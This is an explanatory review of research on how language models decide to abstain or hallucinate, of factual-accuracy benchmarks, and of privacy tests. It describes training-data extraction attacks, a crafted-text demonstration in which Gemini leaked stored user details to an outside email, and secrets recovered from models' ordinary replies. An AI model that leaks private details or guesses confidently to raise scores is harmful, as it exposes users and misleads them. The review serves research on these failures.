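The margin is approximately the sum of contributions from the attention heads and MLP blocks, so researchers can test which of them matter. Nguyen and colleagues picked 72 to 87 promising components in each model and gave each one an adjustable gate that multiplies the component's output by a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They then worked in three steps.

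1. An algorithm adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, they continued with added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed shut they labelled abstention-promoting.
3. Starting again from the result of step 1, they added pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open they labelled commitment-promoting.

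The labelled components made up a median of 5.2% of all heads and MLP blocks. In every model, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones over the first 60% of the layers. Even on questions where the model abstained, the running margin rose through about 80% of the layers before dropping sharply. On questions the model wrongly answered, the margin rose until about 90% of the layers, and the late drop was too small to reverse it.

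Switching the components off gave less clear results. Without the abstention-promoting components, 17.1% of all test questions flipped from abstaining to answering and 7.8% flipped the other way, but two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, account for the difference. In the other eight, the averages are 9.2% and 9.5%. Switching off the commitment-promoting components also made models answer more, with 31.7% of questions flipping to an answer and 3.4% to an abstention. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, and AUROC fell by 0.17 without them, against 0.069 when they removed random components. That supports the claim that this small group matters to the decision, but it is weaker support for a simple contest between components that push for an answer and components that push against one.

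The labels on the questions are also debatable. One SQuAD 2.0 passage says that many of the Labour party's key figures were not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and the question asks whose key figures did return. Ministral 3 3B replied that Labour's did not. This counts as a wrongful answer, though a reader might see it as correcting the question.

### A small policy that reads the components

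Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide, from the contributions of these components, whether the model should answer. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the sign of the margin. This score does not take into account what the answers said. A plain logistic regression on the same inputs gained 10.6 points, so most of the benefit came from using the components separately instead of adding them up.

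Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The share of unanswerable questions that the model answered fell much less, from about 30% to about 25%. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that this share fell from 35% to 8% on KUQ, hardly changed on SQuAD 2.0 (42% to 39%) and rose from 12% to 26% on MuSiQue. With a stricter threshold, the model would answer fewer unanswerable questions but abstain on more answerable ones. Without retraining, the policy also beat the sign of the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two further question sets. The same procedure worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion weights.

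### When a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

An earlier paper, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), examined models' activations on questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of separate features, only a few of them active at a time. One feature was active on names the model could recall facts about, such as LeBron James, and another on names it could not, such as Wilson Brown, an invented player. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 test questions, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown in answer to a question it had previously declined. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The features came from the base model, so post-training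 seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever the model replies as an assistant, and features for familiar people and topics suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport.

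The same mechanism can fail without interference from researchers. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. They suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked the fact it needed. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

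These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their interventions had to be very strong compared with the model's normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan, so the account is incomplete.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) separated invented from real names in Gemma 2 2B perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, though many of the invented names, such as the country "Norlandia", were easy to spot. But amplifying a feature for unrecognized names by up to 50 times produced no extra refusals, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had got nearly 100% refusals in the same model. The two teams used different features and methods, and the feature that failed is at layer 22 of 26, which may be too late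 to change whether the model refuses.

*H-Neurons* (2025) traces hallucination to a small set of neurons, the individual units inside MLP blocks. Amplifying these neurons also made models more likely to accept false premises, flatter the user and follow harmful instructions, which suggests a general tendency to go along with requests. A retest, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such neurons predict hallucinations and, as a group, affect them. But other correlated neurons carry the same signal, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets, so the retest did not confirm that the selected neurons are special.

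### Ignorance and falsehood

A signal that a question is unanswerable or a name is unfamiliar is different from a signal that an answer is false. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's activations must reflect whether it will refuse or make something up, since that is its own behavior, but need not represent whether an answer is correct, which depends on the world. In the small models tested there, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over simple features of the question.

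Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They divided wrong answers by how much the model relied on what it had learned about the subject. A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" has learned little about her. If it answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it relies on a strong association between the two, because Obama lived and worked there. They distinguished the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and measuring how far the model's predictions shifted.

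In Llama 3 8B, detectors identified ungrounded errors, meaning wrong answers that were not based on a strong association, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For errors that were based on a strong association, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69, at worst no better than chance. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of the ungrounded errors and 33% of the association-based ones. The activations seem to show whether the model is recalling something, but a false association looks much like a true one. Although association-based errors made up only 16% of the errors in this test, they were concentrated among well-known subjects, which people may ask about more often.

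Some of the information that probes find inside a model is also available from its output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that the confidence visible in a model's output probabilities accounts for 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to signals from the output raised AUROC by 0.0016 to 0.0596. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, in ordinary text generation, ten simple features of the answer's wording did as well as probes or better. These results weaken the claim that models contain knowledge about their own errors that their output does not reveal. Better abstention may still be possible, since developers can use warning signs from the output as well as from the activations.

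Most of this evidence comes from open models far smaller than today's leading assistants, because outsiders cannot inspect the activations of closed ones. The effect of model size is unclear. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, larger models in the same family generally had more informative margins, whereas the probes in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* did worst on the largest model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that even reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before replying, often show signs along the way of recognizing that a question is unanswerable and then answer it anyway.

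Nearly all of these experiments also use short questions with a single expected answer. A long report may contain hundreds of claims, and a model can get any of them wrong even when it was right to attempt the report.

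## Benchmark tests of factual accuracy

Benchmarks need only a model's answers, so they can cover closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, gives the most detailed picture of the current leading models. The model that answers the most questions correctly also gives wrong answers to more than half of the remaining questions. Another leading model gives wrong answers to only about 4% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

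### What the tests ask and how they score

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. It has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A language model wrote the original version's questions from academic and industry sources. The tested model gets no search tool or documents, so it must rely on what it retained from training, according to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, per 100 questions.

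SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short questions of a more general kind, on subjects such as politics, art and sport. Dates, people, numbers and places make up about three quarters of the answers, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. The set is a cleaned-up selection from SimpleQA, the OpenAI test on which o4-mini guessed so freely. Its main score, F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The formula simplifies to

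F1 = 2 · correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

An extra guess adds one to F1's denominator and, if it is right, two to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises F1 on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 when the set came out in 2025, at 55.6%, so a guess would have raised its score on average if it was more than 28% likely to be right. To raise AA-Omniscience's net score on average, a guess has to be more than 50% likely to be right.

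FACTS, from Google DeepMind, combines four benchmarks that test recall from memory, answers found through web search, answers to questions about images, and answers based on a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 examples and left a private set with Kaggle, a competition platform that runs the tests. The overall score is the average accuracy across the four benchmarks, so a model gets no credit for abstaining. The average can also hide a weakness, because a model that scores 90% on two benchmarks and 40% on the other two gets the same 65% as one that scores 65% on all four.

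Vectara, a company that sells search software, tests only faithfulness to a source. It gives a model a document to summarize, and a classifier judges whether the document supports the summary, regardless of whether the summary is true.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between them is the number of wrong answers, about 12 per 100 questions. On the other 9, the model abstained or gave a partial answer. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as

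rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

For Claude Fable 5.2, this is 12/21, or about 57%. The published scores are rounded, so the exact figure could be from 51% to 63%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a similar rate of 59% in November 2026. Its accuracy is below the third-highest result of 77%, so it must have given at least 13 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Gemini 4 Argon's rate is about 4%, so whatever its accuracy, it gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, a third as many as Claude Fable 5.2. But it also gave fewer right answers. Its net score is not among the top three either, so it is at most 64. With a 4% rate, that means its accuracy is at most about 66%. It may have been able to answer some of the questions it declined, so accuracy can understate what a cautious model knows.

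A model that knows more can therefore be wrong more often, because its number of wrong answers depends on how it handles questions it can't answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leaves at most about 9 questions in 100 unanswered. How bad its 12 errors look depends on the denominator used to calculate the error rate. The table compares it with an invented cautious model that gets 50 questions right, gets 2 wrong and abstains on 48, giving it the same 4% rate as Gemini 4 Argon. For simplicity, the table treats Claude Fable 5.2's remaining 9 answers as abstentions.

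| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 50% |
| F1 | 83% | 66% |
| Net score | 67 | 48 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12% | 2% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 13% | 4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 57% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 does better than the cautious model on the first three measures and worse on the last three. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12L and the cautious model scores 50 − 2L, so Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead if L is below 2.9. That may well be true for someone brainstorming quiz questions, but probably not for someone checking drug doses.

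The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, but people easily misread it as the share of all answers that are wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes this mistake with Gemini 3 Pro, which had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. If both were shares of all answers, they would add up to 142%. The model did not get 46 questions in 100 right, and it gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 41 per 100 questions.

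The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40, for a rate of 20%. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 35 of those 40, so it gets 85 right and abstains on 5. It still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 67% because the denominator, which counts only wrong answers and abstentions, has fallen from 50 to 15.

This has an odd effect on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. A model with Claude Fable 5.2's results earns

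10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) ≈ 10.04 points

If it correctly answered one of the questions on which it had abstained, it would earn

10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00 points

It would lose 0.04 points for giving one more right answer and no more wrong ones. The net score doesn't have this flaw because it would rise by one.

### Changes since late 2025

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13. The table lists high-scoring models since then. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published ones.

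| Model | Period | Test version | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 1 | 36* | 31* | 48% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 1 | 54 | 41* | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 1 | 67 | 24* | 73%* | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 1.1 | 79 | 12* | 57%* | 67 |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with a set half that size in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models' net scores fell as a result. Claude Fable 5.2 still scored far higher on the new set than Claude Fable 5.1 did on the old one, and the difference probably understates the improvement. The change of questions also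 means that OpenAI's models did not necessarily get worse between September, when GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, and November, when GPT-6.2 Astra had 59%.

The grader also changed on August 6, 2026, when GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Artificial Analysis (2026) chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgment and found that most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. That small shift doesn't show how much hallucination rates moved, because the update also changed other tests and AA-Omniscience is only one part of the index.

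Comparisons between successive models on the same version of the benchmark are more reliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51% and scored 4 points higher on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Google achieved a similar reduction earlier in the year. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the model's rate was 38 percentage points below Gemini 3 Pro's, which works out to about 50%.

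The lowest rates have also fallen. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 26% or 28% (the launch announcement gives both figures). In an older copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Grok 4.20 has the lowest, at 17%. The lowest rate is now about 4%, measured on the newer questions.

Models can improve both at knowing facts and at declining to answer when they don't know, as GPT-6 Astra did, but they often improve at only one. Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous accuracy record by 14 points and still guessed on most of the questions it didn't know the answer to. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 set another accuracy record but hallucinated more than the best models on that measure, as Artificial Analysis (2026) noted at its release.

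Larger models tend to answer more questions correctly, but size does not lower the hallucination rate. In the 2025 results, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. The tiny LFM3-1.7B currently has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. On version 1 of the benchmark, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B once had the lowest, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. Neither would be a sensible choice as a source of facts, so a low hallucination rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

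This pattern fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that post-training largely determines whether a model guesses. A 41-point drop between two OpenAI models, with only a modest gain in accuracy, is hard to explain by knowledge alone. The evidence is indirect, though, because the two models differ in many ways besides how OpenAI rewarded abstention.

### Why rankings differ between tests

A model can be prone to one kind of hallucination and not another. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 first authors; 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had done so.

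Kim and colleagues propose a test that divides wrong answers into three groups. They repeat the same question with different wordings, instructions and settings for how the model picks tokens.

- If the model gets the question right at least once, the original error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two" although they know that it was Noah's ark.
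- If the model is never right and never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation".
- If it is never right but expresses doubt at least once, the result counts as expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not regard as hallucination.

Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answered about ten rewordings of each question. Of the questions they got wrong, 62% produced semantic illusions, 36% confabulations and 2% expressions of uncertainty. When an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain was added to the rewordings, confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%.

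A hallucination rate can therefore depend heavily on whether the tester's instructions invite the model to abstain. The result doesn't show that one sentence in a prompt stops a model from confabulating, because a single expression of doubt in any of the variants moves a question out of that group. The model might still answer confidently most of the time.

The line between illusions and confabulations is also less firm than the names suggest. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%. The model may have had a weak grasp of the fact, or it may have guessed right once in many tries. Kim and colleagues point out that asking more variants of a question can turn a confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse.

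These distinctions help explain how rankings can change from test to test. AA-Omniscience presents each question once, so it can't separate a fact the model never learned from one it would have recalled under another wording. It also has no separate grade for a wrong answer that comes with a warning, which Kim and colleagues would not call a hallucination. A model that often abstains can get a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but it loses points on FACTS for every abstention. The ability to judge when to abstain is of little use in Vectara's test, because the document contains everything the summary needs. That test measures whether the model adds or changes anything.

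Results for GPT-6 Astra show that a large improvement on one test may carry over only slightly to another. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 41 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, it met every grading criterion on 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GDP.pdf also tests reasoning and completeness, so most of the failures may not have involved false statements. Still, a company that wanted a model to read contracts would have learned little from the drop on AA-Omniscience.

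Tests of hallucination detectors have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues examined seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty. The detectors missed 23% of answers that expressed uncertainty, but 34% of confabulations. When the instructions invited the model to express doubt, the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. A detector can therefore score well overall partly by flagging answers whose uncertainty is already clear to the reader, while doing worse on confident errors, where people need it most.

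### From benchmark scores to everyday errors

AA-Omniscience is deliberately hard, and the latest version is harder because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could answer. Everyday questions are often much easier. A model with a hallucination rate of 57% gives about 1 wrong answer per 100 questions if it gets 98% of a user's questions right, and about 23 if the user works in an obscure field where it gets only 60% right. These figures are rough because the rate may also change with the subject. Estimating errors in real use requires a sample of the questions people actually ask. Many assistants can also search the web before answering, which AA-Omniscience does not allow.

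Mistakes by the automated grader matter more as models improve. Suppose the grader marks one right answer as incorrect in every 100 questions. For the invented cautious model, this raises the number of errors from 2 to 3 and the hallucination rate from 4% to almost 6%. An error in the reference answers would have the same effect. Small differences between models with low hallucination rates may therefore reflect the grading as much as the models.

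Another risk is that developers can train on published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. When it launched version 1.1, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. This is good evidence that the public questions are representative, but weaker evidence that developers haven't trained on them, because Artificial Analysis had only just replaced the old public set. A later rise in public scores relative to private ones would suggest such training.

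AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified also use questions with short answers, whereas people often ask assistants for whole documents. Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 private legal tasks run by Artificial Analysis, is closer to this kind of work. A panel of three AI judges checks each piece of work against the source documents, and any material hallucination reduces its score to zero, even if it meets every other criterion. A lawyer might treat a brief with an invented precedent the same way. But a brief with one serious falsehood gets the same score as a brief with twenty, or as an accurate one that left out a required argument.

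## Experiments that test whether models keep personal data private

A model that recites a private person's real telephone number would be marked correct on a test of factual recall, but it would have failed to protect that person's privacy. Researchers who test privacy therefore have to establish where a detail came from and whether the recipient should have received it. They have recovered personal details from training text and from material that users gave an assistant, and they have identified people who posted publicly under pseudonyms.

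### Personal details in training text

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team recovered training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated 600,000 samples of about 200 words each and inspected 1,800 that had an unusually high probability. Of these, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data (figures quoted in Schneier, *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2*, 2021). Some of the copied text consisted of names and contact details (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, *Beyond Disclosure*, 2026). The 604 samples are a third of those inspected and 0.1% of all those generated, but neither figure measures how often GPT-2 copies, because the team read only the most suspicious samples.

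Three years later, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 10,000 different passages of training text from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. The passages included poems, paragraphs from novels, abstracts of research papers and account identifiers. More than 93% of them turned up only once. The Good–Turing estimator, which Kalai and colleagues apply to missing facts, implies that roughly 80% of any further memorized passages would have been new, so a bigger budget would have recovered many more.

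KC and colleagues list repetition in the training data, larger models, unusual sequences and longer prompts as factors that make memorization more likely or easier to detect. Longer prompts help because a model given more of the original passage is more likely to continue it correctly. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, confirmed two of these effects for personal data. They looked for email addresses and telephone numbers from the archived correspondence of the energy company Enron, which was in their models' training text. Larger models output more of these details, and models output repeated details more often.

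Makhlouf and colleagues counted an address or number only if it appeared in the archive. This check is necessary because models also invent contact details. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) prints samples from a version of GPT-2 in which only some of the email addresses come from the training data.

Counting only exact copies can also miss near-copies, such as an identity number with one wrong digit. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, took passages from the training data and counted misses, meaning how many of the next ten tokens were not the model's first choice. They class about 90% of training sequences as partially memorized, and they recovered some sequences that had one or two misses. Larger models had fewer misses on average. But a model may also have few misses because the passage is easy to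 predict, and ten tokens provide little evidence.

### Telling memory from prediction

A model can produce a real email address it has never read. If a company's addresses all have the form firstname.surname, a model that has seen a few can work out the rest. A telephone number is harder to guess because little in it apart from the area code follows a pattern.

To separate memory from prediction, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, compare training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. They give the model the start of each passage and compute the probability that it continues word for word. For a passage from the training data, they then calculate

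p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of unseen passages. If there are 999 of them and four score as high as the training passage, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Researchers who claim memorization only when p is at most 1% will wrongly claim it for no more than about 1% of comparable passages that the model never saw. The guarantee depends on how well the two sets match. If the unseen passages are harder to predict for some other reason, the test will find too much memorization.

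Cooper and colleagues compared how often OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, reproduced text it had and had not been trained on. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after that data ends. When the model continued each passage for ten tokens, it matched the original exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. Without the unseen passages, the whole 7.54% would have looked like memorization.

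With 50 tokens, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages, but the rate for unseen text fell to 0.04%. That 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to overlap with the training data. Long exact copies are therefore rare, but they are strong evidence that the text was in the training data.

These were encyclopedia entries, and many personal details are closer to ten tokens long than 50. Finding an extracted email address in the training data proves that the address is real, but the model may have guessed it from a pattern instead of memorizing it. This may make little difference to the owner, since a correctly guessed address works as well as a memorized one. It matters to a developer choosing a remedy, because deleting the address from the training data would not stop the model from guessing it.

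A memorized passage may also never appear in a model's output, because its probability on each attempt can be tiny. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, with newer books by the same authors. After they removed quotations from older works, no 50-token passage in the newer books had a probability above about 10⁻²¹. A passage from the older books counts as memorized if it exceeds this threshold, but it can still be too unlikely to appear in practice. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe.

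By this kind of comparison, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes both tests. The distinction also matters in law because, according to KC and colleagues, the European Data Protection Board considers how likely people are to obtain personal data from a model when assessing whether the model is anonymous.

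Memorization varies widely from one text to another. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested 17 downloadable models and found that even the largest had not memorized most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. About 91% of the Harry Potter text lay in passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing exactly. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel, the share was 0.4%. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that four commercial models have also reproduced long passages from books.

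None of these book results concerns personal data, and they probably exaggerate the risk to an ordinary person, because many websites quote a bestseller while a private address may appear on only one page. Repetition is not essential, however, and Feldman's theorem gives a reason why models would also memorize some rare examples. Because extraction rates vary between books, a low average could still leave a high risk for someone whose telephone number appears on hundreds of copied web pages.

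### What assistants pass on from their users' data

Many assistants have a memory feature that stores facts from past conversations and adds them to the context window of later ones. KC and colleagues distinguish this from memorization. A user can, at least in principle, look through the stored facts and delete one, but nobody can look up one person's record in a model's weights.

An assistant is supposed to use what it remembers, so a tester cannot count every mention of a personal fact as a leak. Tests based on contextual integrity specify a task and a recipient, and label in advance which facts that recipient should receive. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten fictional people, each with about 147 personal details about matters such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. Each person had about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or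 negotiating a lease. On average, a task required sharing about 7 of the details, while 84 were inappropriate to share. The test ignored the rest because they were ambiguous.

To produce these labels, GPT-5 judged each detail for each task from three points of view: those of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if all the judgments agreed. The model under test then received the person's whole memory and wrote a message to the recipient. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked which details the message stated in full. The test has two scores:

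violation rate = details revealed to at least one wrong recipient / details that at least one recipient should not receive

completeness = average share of the necessary details that a message includes

Both measures are needed, because a model that reveals nothing has a violation rate of zero but writes useless messages. The table gives the results when each model wrote five messages per task.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
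|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

A violation rate of 69% means that 69% of the details went to a wrong recipient at least once in more than 200 messages, not that 69% of messages contained a leak. The rate grows with use. GPT-5's rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, with one message per task. If nearly all of the 147 details count toward the rate, 9.6% is about 14 details, or about one newly exposed detail for every three messages.

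When GPT-5 wrote five messages per task, its disclosure rate rose to 25.1% because it revealed different details each time. The increase is partly due to counting details across all five messages. Someone who asks for five drafts of a letter and sends one exposes only the details in that draft.

Some leaks were glaring. One message to an employer's benefits office included the user's divorce case number, and one to a landlord mentioned the user's suspended nursing licence. More often, the models picked the right subject but gave too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial details but also revealed 14% of the financial details the office should not have received.

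Mireshghallah and colleagues found that letting a Qwen3 model reason before answering reduced privacy violations with almost no loss of completeness. Giving GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions reduced both violations and completeness. Adding more inappropriate details to the memory increased violations and left completeness unchanged, so an assistant that stores more about its user may also reveal more that it shouldn't.

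The people in CIMemories are invented, the models date from 2025, and GPT-5 both supplied the labels and was one of the models tested. The judge also uses a strict definition of revealing a detail, so it can miss hints. KC and colleagues imagine a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell an insurer about the diagnosis. A chatbot that has the diagnosis in memory fills in the insurer's form without mentioning cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. A check that looked only for the diagnosis would miss this hint.

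Assistants can also piece together a fact that nobody told them. Suppose a user mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another, and a third contains a directory that lists the code as a counselling programme. Only the three together show that the user is going to counselling on that date. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 fictional cases like this. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, an everyday task that did not require the sensitive fact, and told it not to volunteer private information.

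With the full history in its context window, the model stated the complete fact in at least two of three attempts in 22.9% of cases. The rate was 5.9% to 13.9% with six memory systems that stored and retrieved selected records, and zero without any history. The model completed only about a fifth of the tasks at best, so a more capable assistant might behave quite differently. The cases would still be difficult for any filter that examines records one at a time, because each record looks harmless when the system stores it.

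*Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to test models after fine-tuning and found that training for helpfulness can make a model less able to tell necessary details from inappropriate ones. Such a model might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that adapts a model for its own customers may therefore weaken a built-in guardrail without meaning to.

Newer tests suggest that the problem continued after the 2025 models. *PiSAs* (2026) examines agents that serve several users at once, including some running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Private details attached to other information reached users who should not have seen them in 15.1% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for a separate group of general personal details.

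Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested the memory features of five commercial assistants: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. In June and July 2026 they held thousands of conversations as two fictional users, then asked the assistants what information they had about these users. The users' personal details were unusual, so the assistants were unlikely to produce them by guessing or from general knowledge. The memory lists shown to users contained on average about 20% fewer details than the assistants had stored.

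Deleting everything in memory greatly reduced what the assistants revealed, but all five still disclosed something afterwards, including details about health and self-harm. In a separate demonstration using crafted text, Gemini disclosed stored details to an outside email recipient, with a leakage rate of 31.9%. Being able to inspect and delete what a memory feature holds is therefore a smaller advantage over memorization than it seems.

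### Traces of a secret in ordinary output

All these tests look for a secret in the words of the output. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a secret can also affect output that never mentions it. They gave a random number to eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and told them to keep it private. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then trained a separate program to guess the number from statistical patterns in the models' replies to ordinary requests.

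The program recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered the whole four-digit number in 82% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast revealed essentially nothing about four-digit numbers. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that a model instructed to protect a number tends to avoid it, which leaves a gap where the number would otherwise have appeared.

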